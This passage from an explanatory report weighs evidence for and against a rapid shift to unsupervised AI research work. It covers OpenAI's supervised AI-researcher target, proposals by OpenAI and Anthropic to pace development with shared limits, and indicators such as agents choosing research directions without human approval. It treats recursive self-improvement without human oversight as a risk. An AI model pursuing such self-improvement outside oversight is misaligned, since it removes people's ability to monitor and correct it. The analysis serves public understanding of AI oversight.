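The case for a rapid shift is weakest in linking faster research to more unsupervised work. OpenAI says its planned AI researcher will work under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 target without any increase in unsupervised work as defined here. It also doubts that rapid RSI is necessarily desirable and says it does not know how to reach full RSI safely. Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in October that four conditions for models to build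 better successors had not been met, according to EconoTimes.

Developers might also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and wrote that developers must avoid RSI without human oversight. Kaplan also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code, so a limit on loss alone would not cap how well agents work by themselves. Anthropic expects its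 figures, including the share of work Claude leads, to shift if companies coordinate their pace. A flatter curve in 2027 could therefore result from an agreement rather than a technical limit.

### What would change each view

Narayanan and Kapoor think a single product release should not change anyone's view. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they call it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not count against their view, but evidence from diffusion should. If agents in accounting, customer service and hospital administration all went from 10% to 50% unsupervised by the end of 2028, and ordinary employers kept them that way after the first serious losses, their timescale of decades would be hard to defend.

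Some people who doubt that the shift will be rapid have said in advance what evidence would change their minds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a real fourfold productivity gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. Anthropic's staff had estimated a gain of about that size, but the author doubted it. The author also guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubling, due mostly to AI, is fairly close to that, although it covers only well-specified tasks.

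Evidence about judgement would be more informative than another rise in the amount of code. Anthropic compared its models with people at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model chose better than the person 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. If that figure kept rising and companies began letting agents choose research directions without approval, the case for a rapid shift would be much stronger.

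The case for a rapid shift would be weaker if the share of work Claude leads stayed below 50% throughout 2027 without any agreement to slow down, or if Anthropic still found no work at AL5 by then. It wouldn't change much if OpenAI missed its March 2028 target by a few months. It would be weakened more if automated researchers worked well at OpenAI and Anthropic but employers elsewhere still had people approve their agents' actions, because faster research would not have sped up diffusion.
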